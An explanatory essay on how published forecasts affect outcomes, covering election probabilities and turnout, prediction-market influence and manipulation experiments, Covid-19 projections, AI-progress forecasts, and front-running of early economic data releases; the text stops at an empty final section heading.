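Election forecasters now often publish a candidate's chance of winning, and a small lead in votes can mean a large lead in probability. In an invented Senate race that Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) used in *Projecting Confidence*, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote had an 87% chance of winning. They showed 4,151 Americans either an expected vote share, the equivalent probability or both, and asked what they thought would happen. These are the average answers for that race:

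| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected something close to a landslide. Across all versions of the race, about 9% of them gave a vote share within one point of the probability they were shown, which suggests they had confused the two. People who saw the probability were also more certain about who would win, by 7 points on a 100-point scale.

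The table only partly supports Westwood and colleagues' claim that probabilities confuse the public. People who saw the probability had a worse idea of the margin than those who saw the vote share, but a better idea of how likely the candidate was to win. The correct answer in the last column was 87%, and people who saw the probability were 17 points too low, while those who saw the vote share were 27 points too low.

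Around 93% of the people in this experiment said they would vote, whichever version they saw, but they risked nothing by saying so. To test behaviour, Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play a voting game for money. In each of five rounds, a player joined one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for it. The player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, players saw their team's expected vote share and its chance of winning, both of which the researchers had generated at random.

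When the chance of winning was 20 points away from even, players were 3.4 percentage points less likely to vote (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 40 points away, the drop was 6.9 percentage points (3.6 to 10.2). Differences in vote share had no detectable effect. Players seem to have judged roughly whether the race was still open rather than calculated their odds. A deciding vote was worth $4, so a player who cared only about money should have voted only if there was more than a 25% chance of casting it, which is rarely true unless the race is almost exactly even. In follow-up games, telling players how large their group was also made no difference.

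This discouragement was about the same for leading and trailing teams. If real elections work the same way, a forecast lowers turnout without favouring either side. A candidate who leads 51 to 49 will lose if about 4% of her voters stay at home and everyone else votes, but she will still win if 4% of each side stays at home.

The suggestion that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 depends on her supporters having seen more of them, or taken them more seriously, than Trump's supporters did. Westwood and colleagues offer some evidence for this. The websites that published win probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences, and in their first experiment probabilities raised certainty most when the candidate was ahead. Forecasts gave Clinton a 70% to 99% chance, and she lost Michigan by 0.2 points and Pennsylvania by 0.7. An effect as large as the one in the study's game could account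 for those margins, but nobody observed how many of her supporters stayed at home because of a forecast. *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"*, a reply from the research team, acknowledges that the work can't settle whether forecasts were decisive.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. But an exit poll leaves far less doubt about the result than a forecast does. In one field experiment, phone callers who told people that polls showed a close race had a substantial effect on turnout among those they reached. Postcards with a similar message had no effect in that experiment or in those of Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), though no one can know who read the postcards.

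Biggs argues that experiments give a lower limit for the effect of a belief, because people half suspect that the researchers are deceiving them. This argument is more reasonable for placebos than for elections. A voter may trust a famous forecaster more than an experimenter, but she also hears from campaigns and friends and may vote out of habit, which could make a forecast affect her less than it would in an experiment.

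### Donors, parties and journalists

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that prediction market prices affect elections mainly through elites such as donors, party leaders and editors, and that direct effects on ordinary voters are the exception. This is plausible, since each of these people can influence thousands of votes. A donor who sees a candidate's price collapse may decide not to give, and because the price is public, she also knows that other donors have seen it. But the paper has little evidence that elites respond more than ordinary voters. It cites an online voting experiment and the work of Rothschild and Malhotra, who tested members of the public but no donors, politicians or journalists.

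Nechepurenko's main political example is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. On Polymarket, the price of a contract on his withdrawal rose from about 19% before his debate with Donald Trump on 27 June to about 50% the next day, and he withdrew on 21 July. Nechepurenko says that donors, party figures and journalists came to use the price in judging whether Biden could continue, but accepts that the evidence can't show whether the price hastened his decision. The debate itself may explain both the price rise and the pressure on him.

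To predict which price movements will influence elites, Nechepurenko proposes a "Signal Credibility Index". It multiplies three quantities: a measure of whether price changes build on each other or reverse, a measure of how far traders are all buying or all selling, and a measure of how widely positions are spread among traders. He applies it to the price of a Trump victory after three events:

| Event in 2024 | Immediate change | Change after four hours | Index |
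|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Trump debate | +11.1 cents | +2.0 cents | about 0.15 |
| Attempt to assassinate Trump | +10.9 cents | +10.9 cents | about 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 cents | −2.0 cents | about 0.22 |

By these scores, only the assassination attempt should have strongly affected elites. But the scores are less exact than they look. Nechepurenko had no figures for how concentrated traders' positions were, so he assumed the same moderate level for all three events. He estimated how one-sided the trading was from another study's descriptions. One-sided trading also scores high on the index, and he acknowledges that it can be a sign of manipulation in a thin market.

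The index has another problem in the Biden case. Nechepurenko concludes from the quick reversal in Trump's price that the market's signal about Biden didn't last. But Biden's withdrawal was traded as a separate contract, and its price was still about 50% the day after the debate.

More importantly, Nechepurenko didn't compare the scores with anything that donors or party leaders did. "Strong" and "weak" are therefore untested predictions about influence. He says the size of the effect "remains an open empirical question".

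Most other evidence about elites comes from what they said afterwards. Westwood and colleagues cite James Comey, then director of the FBI, who said he had been certain Clinton would win when he told Congress shortly before the 2016 election that he was reopening the investigation into her emails. They also cite reports that the Obama administration responded mildly to Russian interference partly because it expected her to win. If forecasts produced that confidence, they may have hurt her more through these two decisions than by keeping voters at home. But ordinary polls also showed her ahead, and officials might have been just as confident without published probabilities.

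It is easier to show that journalists report forecasts than that their coverage changes results, and the evidence here shows only that they report them. In the last three months of the 2016 campaign, American cable news channels mentioned election probabilities about 16 times a day. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that CNN and CNBC have since agreed to use live data from the prediction market Kalshi.

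A mistake in a live forecast on election night in 2018 created something close to a natural experiment on traders. FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and, at about 8:15 p.m., gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on the betting exchange PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on American government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Westwood and colleagues take this as a sign that forecasts still influenced markets after 2016. They are probably right, but traders watching the same partial counts could have made the same mistake on their own.

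### Was the most visible market the least accurate?

Nechepurenko also claims that Polymarket, the most visible platform in 2024, was the least accurate. If so, the prices most likely to influence people were also the least reliable. The claim is based on *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025), which analysed more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the campaign. It found that 93% of markets on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

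These percentages aren't directly comparable because the exchanges listed different questions. Polymarket offered many bets on questions such as a candidate's exact margin of victory or whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech, and these markets were the least accurate. Good Authority reports that once Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of market, Polymarket and Kalshi did not differ significantly in accuracy. PredictIt, which was much smaller, was still more accurate than both. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that larger, better-known markets aren't necessarily more accurate.

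On the presidential race alone, the order was reversed. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* calculates average daily Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.166 for Polymarket, 0.185 for Kalshi and 0.219 for PredictIt over the final month. But this is only one election, and because Trump won, the exchange that priced him highest was bound to score best, whether its traders were better informed or just more inclined to bet on him. In nineteen Senate races, a somewhat better test, Polymarket and Kalshi both scored 0.090.

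### Covid-19 projections

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published a report estimating that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments imposed no controls and people didn't change their behaviour. The team recommended strict measures to suppress the disease. The same day, the British government asked people to avoid non-essential contact, and a week later it announced a lockdown.

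In a 2021 paper, *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, Philippe van Basshuysen and three colleagues argue that this model may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. Such influence can make a model worse at predicting an epidemic, but they suggest that a model can also succeed in another sense, by changing the epidemic's course.

A missed projection is hard to judge, since a forecast of disaster may fail either because people heeded it or because it was wrong. Suppose a model predicts 8,000 hospital admissions a week if nothing changes and 2,500 if the government closes schools and pubs. The government closes them, and hospitals admit 2,000 people a week. The low number of admissions doesn't show that the 8,000 forecast was wrong, because that forecast assumed no closures. The forecast to check is 2,500, which was fairly close.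 If the model had predicted 6,000 admissions with the closures, it would have been wrong about either the disease or the measures, and the government's response wouldn't explain the error.

Researchers can also check assumptions that don't depend on how people respond to a forecast. The Imperial team assumed that about 0.9% of infected people would die. Antibody surveys can later show how many people were infected, which helps researchers judge whether that figure was roughly right. Records from the first weeks can show how fast infections were spreading before people changed their behaviour. If the assumptions were badly wrong, the projection was mistaken even if it frightened people into doing something useful.

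A good model may also have had no effect. Crediting the Imperial report with saving lives requires evidence that people would have acted later, or not at all, without it. By mid-March, the British public had seen reports of overwhelmed hospitals in Italy, and several other European governments had already imposed lockdowns. Mobile phone data can show how far people had cut their movements before 16 March, and the minutes of advisory meetings can show whether officials changed their plans after seeing the model. Comparing places with similar outbreaks helps only if some of them paid much less attention to the forecast, and such places are hard to find when a forecast makes headlines around the world. Without such evidence, a forecaster can excuse any false alarm by claiming that people acted on the forecast.

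### Forecasts of fast AI progress

People who forecast rapid progress in AI disagree about whether publishing their forecasts makes a dangerous race more likely. If companies and governments read that very powerful AI is only a few years away, and know their rivals have too, each has a reason to spend more and take fewer precautions. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* is an obvious example of a forecast that raises this worry, because it argued that AI as capable as humans was plausible by 2027 and that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

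The opposite argument is that alarming forecasts lead people to act against the danger. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* compares forecasts about AI with those about climate change, where warnings have helped prompt investment in green technology. It also suggests that forecasters disagree about AI risk partly because they assume different responses without saying so. For example, one may expect governments to regulate strictly, while another expects them to do nothing.

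Both arguments could be right about the same report, since a company may react to the prediction that AI will soon be powerful while a regulator reacts to the prediction that it will be dangerous. The essay gives no measurements, and no one appears to have published an estimate of how much any forecast has sped up or slowed down AI development. This would be hard to estimate because AI companies see their own test results before the public does. If they spend more after an optimistic forecast, they may be reacting to the same progress that led the forecaster to make it. Researchers could show different forecasts to randomly chosen investors or officials and ask what they would fund, but this would measure only what people say they would do, as the first of the two turnout experiments did.

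## Front-running: acting before the rest of a forecast's audience

A correct forecast that anyone can read for free may make money only for the people who act on it first. Suppose a share trades at 100 and will trade at 103 once everybody knows a new forecast of the company's earnings. The first reader buys at 100 and gains 3. As others follow, the price rises, and somebody who buys at 102 gains 1. A reader who buys at 103 gains nothing, although the forecast is right. The first buyer's gain comes from the seller, who could have had 103 by waiting.

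A trader might act first because she saw the forecast early, through a paid feed or a leak. She might also have received it when everyone else did and worked out faster what it meant for the price. Or she might predict how other readers will react. If she expects excited buyers to push the share to 106 before it settles at 103, she can buy at 103, when the forecast is already widely known, and sell at 105. Publishing to everyone at once removes only the advantage of seeing the forecast early.

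All of these advantages are worth more to actors with more money. A 3% gain is worth $30 to someone with $1,000 and up to $300,000 to a fund with $10 million, though the fund's own buying will raise the price it pays.

### Foreknowledge that adds nothing to total wealth

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that knowing the future first can be very profitable for one person even when it is worthless to the community as a whole. He imagined a community that lives on corn. Each person has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if the harvest is good, or 80 if it is bad. They all have the same tastes and put the chance of a good harvest at 60%. They can trade claims to next year's corn, some paying out only after a good harvest and others only after a bad one. Trading is free, prices adjust at once, and nobody can plant more corn or store it.

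Under these assumptions, a claim to one unit after a good harvest costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit after a bad harvest costs 0.5, because corn will be scarcer then. Each person's holdings are worth 200 units today. If one person learns for certain that the harvest will be good, he can put all his wealth into good-harvest claims at 0.3. When the news gets out, their price rises to 0.5 and his wealth rises to 333 units. If the whole community had heard the news together, prices would have changed, but each person would still have had 100 units this year and 200 the next. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing for such news.

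He also noticed that the informed person has an incentive to publicise the news once he has bought. A free forecast in the newspaper may therefore come from someone who has already taken a position and needs others to react.

The result changes when people can produce things. Suppose each person can give up one unit of corn now to get 2.5 units next year, but has to choose between a crop for a good year and a crop for a bad one. At the original prices the bad-year crop is worth 1.25 and the good-year crop 0.75, so everyone plants for a bad year. Even someone who secretly knows the year will be good plants for a bad one, because he can sell his claims to the useless crop before anyone finds out. If the news is public instead, prices change and everybody plants the right crop, which makes the community richer. Secret foreknowledge still only moves wealth from one person to another.

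The private profit from knowing something first is usually far larger than the benefit to production, so people may spend too much on finding out early. Hirshleifer's example is a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces $5 worth of useful knowledge about which horse is fastest. Several owners may still split the cost, because each expects to win money from the others.

Public news can do harm if it comes too early. Suppose one farmer would lose his crop in a drought and another would lose his in a flood. They can agree to insure each other, but not once they know from a forecast which is coming. Hirshleifer showed that cautious people might pay to keep such news back until they had traded. The early news does no such harm if they have already made their arrangements, which he thought the more realistic case.

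Real traders also face limits that his model leaves out. His example is Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin in the 1790s and could in principle have speculated on cotton and on the land that grew it. But Whitney could bet only what he had or could raise, and many other events might have moved the price of cotton.

### The two-second lead on consumer sentiment

The University of Michigan surveys American households about the economy and publishes a consumer confidence index that can move the stock market. From 2007 to July 2013, the index's distributor, Thomson Reuters, sold early access. *Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) describes about a dozen high-speed trading clients who each paid more than $6,000 a month to receive the index two seconds before 9:55 a.m. Ordinary Reuters clients received it at 9:55, and the university posted it on its website at 10:00.

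Hu and colleagues studied trading in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 2009 onwards. On announcement days, traders traded an average of 2,855 contracts in the first second of early access, compared with 87 a second on a quiet day. Bad news lowered the price by about 0.10% in that second, and good news raised it by about 0.07%. More than four-fifths of each change came in the first 200 milliseconds, and then the price stopped moving. Like the reader who buys at 103, the ordinary clients at 9:55 could trade only after the price had moved.

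Hu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the early release made the market more efficient. After similar economic announcements that everyone received at once, the price kept drifting for several seconds, and fast traders could deal with slower ones who hadn't caught up. The price drifted this way after the Michigan index only once Reuters had ended the early release. Selling early access had led fast traders to deal mostly with each other. This is good evidence about how quickly the market adjusted, but the arrangement protects ordinary investors only if they know about it and don't trade during the two-second early release. Hu and colleagues also accept that faster price adjustment doesn't necessarily make people better off.

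*Tiered Information Disclosure* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used data that identified trades by 26 high-speed firms, and estimated that these firms made $41,637 from the early look in a sample of 118 shares. Scaled up to more than 7,000 shares on two exchanges, that comes to about $2.5 million, not counting futures. Anyone whose offer still stood at the old price could have lost money. Dealers who expect such losses widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, so everyone who trades pays more. The estimated profits are consistent with such a cost, but they don't show how much of it fell on small investors.

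The public objection was mainly about fairness. Dennis Kelleher, who ran an investors' advocacy group, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Early release of economic data to high-speed traders upsets some* (2013) why anyone should have confidence in such markets. Reuters suspended the early release that July under pressure from New York's attorney general.

Complicated information gives fast readers a longer lead. For a time, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, sent companies' filings to a small group of investors before the public. Jackson, Jiang and Mitts found in *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?* that informed traders took minutes to work this information into share prices. A computer can almost instantly compare one number with what the market expected, but a filing has to be interpreted. Investors who can interpret it quickly would keep much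 of their advantage even if everyone received the document at the same second.

Some traders also seem to know roughly what an announcement will contain before its release. *Price Drift Before US Macroeconomic News* (2017) reports that, for nine of the 20 American announcements that moved markets between 2008 and 2014, prices began to drift before the release in the direction the news later pushed them. Leaks could explain this, but so could traders making good forecasts of their own.

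### Early information from a statistics office

In early 2024, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the country's main inflation figures, emailed explanations of its methods to people the economist called "super users". The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *BLS Reduced Risk of Improper Disclosure of Essential Economic Information* (2026) describes three emails, to groups of 19, 7 and 50 people at banks, investment firms and trading companies. One discussed a new way of calculating used-car prices two weeks before the bureau explained it publicly. The other two were about unusual figures for housing costs.

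*Housing inflation data mystery deepens as government says email to ‘super users’* (Saraiva and Curran, 2024) reported that the bureau said it had no official list of super users. *JPMorgan and Other Wall Street Giants Were on a Government Economist’s "super user" list* (Fabbro, 2024) reported that the economist appeared to have made the list personally. The emails did not give the next inflation figure, but someone who understands why measured housing costs jumped one month can better predict whether they will jump again, and so trade before the next release.

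It is unclear whether anyone profited. In a letter to the bureau, the Senate HELP Committee (2024) claimed that the information immediately affected trading. The inspector general's auditors found no evidence that it gave the recipients an advantage. Both could be right, because one email contained a mistaken conclusion and a trader who relied on it might have lost money. But the auditors used interviews, policies and the bureau's internal messages, which were unlikely to reveal a trading profit.

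Two other mistakes that year involved the figures themselves. In May, a contractor began a routine file transfer two minutes too soon, and the software put the inflation figures on the bureau's public website 31 minutes before their release time. The auditors found that people had opened them through 72 internet service providers. In August, a technical fault delayed a preliminary revision of the national job figures by 34 minutes, and staff gave it to people who telephoned or emailed in the meantime. Anybody could have called, but few people outside finance would have thought to. Each mistake gave a trader who had the figures about a thousand times as long to act on them as the Michigan clients had.

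### Stock-market predictors after publication

Finance researchers publish a kind of forecast when they report that shares with some characteristic, such as a recent rise in price, tend to do better than others. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) tracked 97 such predictors from 80 studies. For most predictors, they measured the return from buying the fifth of shares predicted to do best and selling short the fifth predicted to do worst. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

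| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| During the original study's data | 0.582% |
| After the data ended, before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

"Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?" estimates that, compared with each predictor's own record in the original study, returns were 26% lower after that study's data ended and 58% lower after publication. An investor who followed the journals would have earned less than half of what the studies had found, before trading costs.

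Investors may have read the studies and traded the opportunity away, but part of it may never have existed. Researchers who test enough patterns will find some that worked only by luck, and those will fade in new data even if nobody publishes them. McLean and Pontiff separated the two effects by using the gap, nearly five years on average, between the end of a study's data and its publication. Patterns that worked only by luck should fade as soon as the data ends, so they attribute at most 26 points, the fall during that gap, to statistical bias. The bias may account for less than that, because some traders may have read drafts before publication. That leaves at least 32 points as the effect of publication.

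The additional fall in returns after publication suggests that higher risk can't explain all of the original returns. If shares with these characteristics returned more only because they were riskier, publication should make no difference, since investors who understood the risk would still want to be paid for it. Risk may explain some of the returns that remained.

McLean and Pontiff found that returns fell more for predictors with the highest original returns. They take this as a sign of investors learning, but luck would produce the same pattern, because it is most likely to have inflated the most striking results. Their other evidence is stronger. Returns fell further where shares were easy and cheap to trade, and after publication both trading volume and short selling of the shares with lower predicted returns increased. Luck alone wouldn't explain this increase in trading. The data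 end in 2013, so they can't show whether investors now use published research faster.

### A stock-picker with followers

A famous investor can move a price by making a prediction. Suppose she buys a share at 100 and then announces that the price will reach 120. Thousands of admirers buy shares too, and by evening the price is 110. The company has not changed, but her forecast already looks good and she has a profit of 10.

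A follower who buys at 110 may have good reason to. If the forecaster is usually right about companies, the share may still be cheap. But he can't tell how much of the rise reflects her knowledge and how much comes from other people copying her. Another trader who knows nothing about the company might buy at 102 when he sees the announcement and sell to her followers at 109.

The effect of this kind of self-fulfilling forecast may not last. If the company's profits justify a price of only 100, the share will eventually fall back, and the followers who bought at 110 will lose 10. The effect can last longer if her followers buy newly issued shares, because the money then goes to the company instead of to previous owners, and the company may use it to build a profitable factory.

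Her warnings can also turn out wrong because people act on them. If she announces that investments in start-ups will pay badly, some investors will withdraw their money. The remaining funds can then choose to back only the most promising start-ups, and may earn better returns than before. If they do, she will look wrong, like the economist who forecast the wheat glut.

### When early trading helps people who don't trade

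Defenders of early trading argue that it brings information into prices sooner, and that many other people rely on prices. Their argument is most convincing when someone outside the market can use the extra time. Suppose traders foresee a poor harvest and buy wheat in March. A miller sees the price rise and orders grain from abroad, so there is more bread in the autumn than there would otherwise have been. People who buy bread benefit even if they have never traded wheat. They would have gained little if the price had risen too late for the miller to act, or if he had already read the same harvest forecast.

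The Michigan early release let share prices adjust two seconds before 9:55, which is too little time for anyone outside the market, such as a factory setting its output, to make use of. Hu and colleagues make a more modest case for it: prices settled sooner after the news, and volatile prices are costly for anyone who has to trade. That could slightly help people whose pension funds trade for them, unless dealers' wider margins cancelled the benefit.

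Published research has its effects over a longer period. If investors learn from a paper that certain companies' shares are too cheap, and their buying corrects the price, those companies may be able to raise money on better terms for years. McLean and Pontiff's results make this plausible, but they measured investors' returns, not what companies did with their higher share prices.

Fast trading also has drawbacks that traders' profits don't reflect. Wu and colleagues cite theoretical work in which firms spend too much on fast trading technology, as Hirshleifer's horse owners do on their race. They also argue that very fast trading can discourage slower investors from studying companies' long-term prospects. An analyst has less reason to spend months studying a company if faster firms can detect her first purchases and raise the price before she finishes buying. Prices would then reflect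 each announcement sooner but contain less of the information that takes months to find.

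## Distorting the published number to change what people do

Unlike someone who front-runs a forecast for profit, someone who distorts one may be willing to lose money on it. If a campaign buys contracts on its own candidate and pushes the price from 50% to 70%, it has changed only the published number, not the votes or the result, and it has probably overpaid. But donors who had given up on the candidate may now send cheques, and the campaign can treat the loss on the bet as an advertising cost.

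Some candidates have openly encouraged this. Giberson's *More on Prediction Market Manipulation* mentions James Miceli, a candidate for Congress in Massachusetts whose website asked supporters to buy his shares in a play-money market. An essay from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes a hypothetical film studio that spends part of its marketing budget betting that a film will take more than $100 million in its opening weekend. The studio then shows reporters the rising price as evidence of public excitement.

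### What it costs to move a price

Some prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that sells both sides of a bet and raises the price of whichever side people buy. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposed basing such a program on a scoring rule that rewards traders who improve the forecast and charges those who make it worse. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the price from *p* to *q* makes *b* ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens and *b* ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't (*Logarithmic market scoring*, 2024). The larger *b* is, the more money it takes to move the price.

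Suppose *b* is $1,000 and the campaign moves the price from 50% to 70%. It pays $511 for 847 contracts, each worth $1 if the candidate wins. If she does, the campaign makes $336, and if she loses, it loses the whole $511. If 50% was the right probability, the campaign loses about $87 on average. In general the expected loss is *b* times the relative entropy of *p* to *q*, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

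*b* [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))]

Small changes are very cheap, and large ones are much more expensive:

| Price moved from 50% to | Average loss with *b* = $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 55% | $5 |
| 60% | $20 |
| 70% | $87 |
| 90% | $511 |

These figures are for moving the price once. Another trader who knows that 50% is right can push the price back down and expect to make the same $87 that the campaign expects to lose. To keep the price at 70%, the campaign has to pay again after every correction, so ten corrections would cost it about $870. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* interprets *b* as the price that a market's sponsor pays for information. If the sponsor pays little, the market price is cheap to distort and traders earn little by correcting it. Where traders bet directly against each other, the cost of distortion depends on how many offers are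 near the current price.

### How a manipulator could make a market more accurate

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* that a manipulator's expected loss, like the campaign's, can help the market. They modelled a market in which one trader wants the price close to a target the other traders don't know. The others expect to win money from him, so they have more reason to research the event. In the model, the manipulator's average target has no effect on the price, and greater uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate.

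A particular attempt to manipulate a market can still succeed. In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson separates the effect of one trade, judged after the fact, from the effect of knowing in advance that manipulators may be present. Suppose a market stands at 50% and a large buyer appears. Half of such buyers are insiders who know the true chance is 70%, and half are campaigns that know nothing, in which case the true chance is still 50%. Sensible traders will let the price rise to 60%. That is ten points too high if the buyer is a campaign and ten points too low if the buyer is an insider, but right on average.

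A price can be right on average and still be inaccurate, though. Without campaigns, the insider could have moved the price all the way to 70%. Manipulators help the market only if the chance to win their money attracts enough research to make up for this lost accuracy. Traders also can't easily tell manipulators from insiders. In Huang and Shoham's model, from *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, a manipulator who doesn't care about profit pretends to be a trader with very favourable news.

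Hanson and Oprea's result therefore depends on several conditions, and Hanson accepts that the theory is no guarantee. Traders must be right, on average, about how badly the manipulator wants to move the price. They must also have enough money to bet against him and be able to learn more about the event. The 2004 version of the paper, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, also assumed that traders care only about their average winnings, whereas real traders are often reluctant to risk a large loss for a small expected gain.

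Laboratory evidence is mixed. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, some traders had a stake in what onlookers would forecast from the prices. They tried to move the prices, but the onlookers' forecasts were no less accurate. However, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found that determined, well-funded manipulators could make prices uninformative and mislead people who relied on them. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* found that managers who merely suspected manipulation trusted the market less and chose worse policies, even when nobody had manipulated it.

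### Racetracks and election betting

Early field studies found that distorted prices recovered quickly. In 1998, the economist Colin Camerer published an experiment in which he bet on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that the effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

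*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examines the election betting that flourished in New York between 1880 and 1944. Bettors wagered $158 million, in 2000 dollars, on the 1916 elections, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials bet openly, and Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, was said to keep a betting fund. In 1916, Democrats accused their opponents of sending money to Wall Street to worsen Woodrow Wilson's odds. They feared that upstate farmers would desert Wilson if the farmers thought he would lose and thought others might find out how they had voted. Rhode and Strumpf found that prices returned to near their earlier level within days of such alleged attacks. But, as Rasooly and Rozzi point out, it's hard to know from historical records where a price would have gone without an attack.

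In a more recent case, on 15 October 2004, a single investor on the online exchange TradeSports sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. Rhode and Strumpf found that three minutes after the selling stopped, its effect was no longer distinguishable from ordinary price changes. A smaller attack that September, which lowered the price by 13 points, had a detectable effect for about 45 minutes after it ended.

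Rhode and Strumpf also made random bets of their own on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange, during the 2000 presidential campaign. The bets came to about 2% of all trading, and prices usually recovered within hours. But they made only 15 bets, on two closely linked markets, so they could easily have missed a small effect that lasted for weeks.

### Random bets on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a website where users bet on thousands of questions. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to one of three groups. In one group they bought "Yes" until the price rose by five percentage points, in another they bought "No" until it fell by five points, and in the third they did nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days, then once more after 60 days.

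The bets put the "Yes" and "No" groups ten points apart, and other traders only partly closed the gap:

| Time since the bets | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Two months after a five-point push, prices were still distorted by nearly three points on average. Part of the explanation may be that traders learn from the price. Someone who thought an event had a 50% chance may see it trading at 55% and conclude that other people know something. Traders who disagree with the new price may also be unwilling to bet enough to reverse it. In a simulation with 11 traders who ignored the price in forming their opinions, trading reversed about 40% of the push. With 61 such traders, it reversed 82%. When the 11 traders instead adopted the market price as their own belief, trading reversed none of the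 push.

Some of the real markets resisted better than others. Rasooly and Rozzi compared the gap that remained after a week:

| Feature of the market | Gap where high or present | Gap where low or absent | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.04 |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 0.10 |
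| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 0.06 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points | 0.07 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.19 |

All five differences are in the direction that Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts, but only the one for recent trading is significant at the usual 5% level. These differences also can't show that the features caused the resistance, since busy markets differ from quiet ones in other ways. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 traders each, a gap of more than six points remained after a week.

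These results don't transfer directly to a presidential election market. Manifold users traded in the site's own currency, which they could donate to charity but not exchange for cash. The experiment excluded any market that would have cost more than $2 to move by five points. In an included market correctly priced near 50%, a trader who reversed the push could expect to earn at most about ten cents for charity. Most of the markets also had little trading. When planning their next experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi counted only 104 markets, out of more than 500, that had received a bet and had any trading in the day before it. Hanson and Oprea's argument requires that traders can profit from correcting a manipulator, and in this experiment they had little to gain.

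Rasooly and Rozzi ran a follow-up experiment with real money after Manifold introduced contracts in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they moved prices up or down by four points in 110 markets, at an average cost of $15.72. The eight-point gap between the raised and lowered markets shrank to 5.9 points after a day and 4.6 after six days. Manifold then closed the markets, but 89 had a seventh day of prices, with a gap of 3.5 points. Real money didn't prevent the distortion from lasting several days. It is less clear whether it made prices recover faster, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap on day six runs from about 1.8 to 7.5 points.

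Nobody has repeated the experiment on the largest markets. Rasooly and Rozzi expect that if someone moved the price by the same amount there, the change might last longer, because it would cost more to reverse and traders might take such an expensive bet more seriously. In their data, though, prices recovered faster in busier markets, and a presidential race also has polls that give traders a reason to disagree with the price.

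### How rich a manipulator has to be

Large bets are easier to study in a simulation. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a very rich trader who values the contract ten points too high and never changes his mind. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error, or about 67 times as much as the average trader had.

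A whale with a share below that threshold can still distort the price. Smart and colleagues also derived a formula in which the error in the settled price equals the whale's share of the money multiplied by the error in his valuation. A whale with 40% of the money who overvalues the contract by ten points raises the price by four. The formula has no threshold, so 40% is probably where the error became large enough to stand out from the simulation's normal price changes. A manipulator may also be willing to overpay by much more than ten points. By the same formula, a trader with only 10% of the money who would pay nearly $1 for a contract worth 50 cents would raise the price by almost five points.

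Smart and colleagues then let the other traders base their beliefs partly or entirely on the market price. Moderate reliance on the price made little difference to how quickly it recovered from the whale's bets, but when traders relied on it entirely, it recovered more slowly and swung up and down. The simulated traders had an important advantage over real ones because they received fresh, fairly accurate information about the race at every step, while real traders may wait weeks for a good poll. The simulated whale also bets only because of his mistaken belief, so the model can't show how much somebody would spend to influence an election.

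### The 2024 bets on Trump

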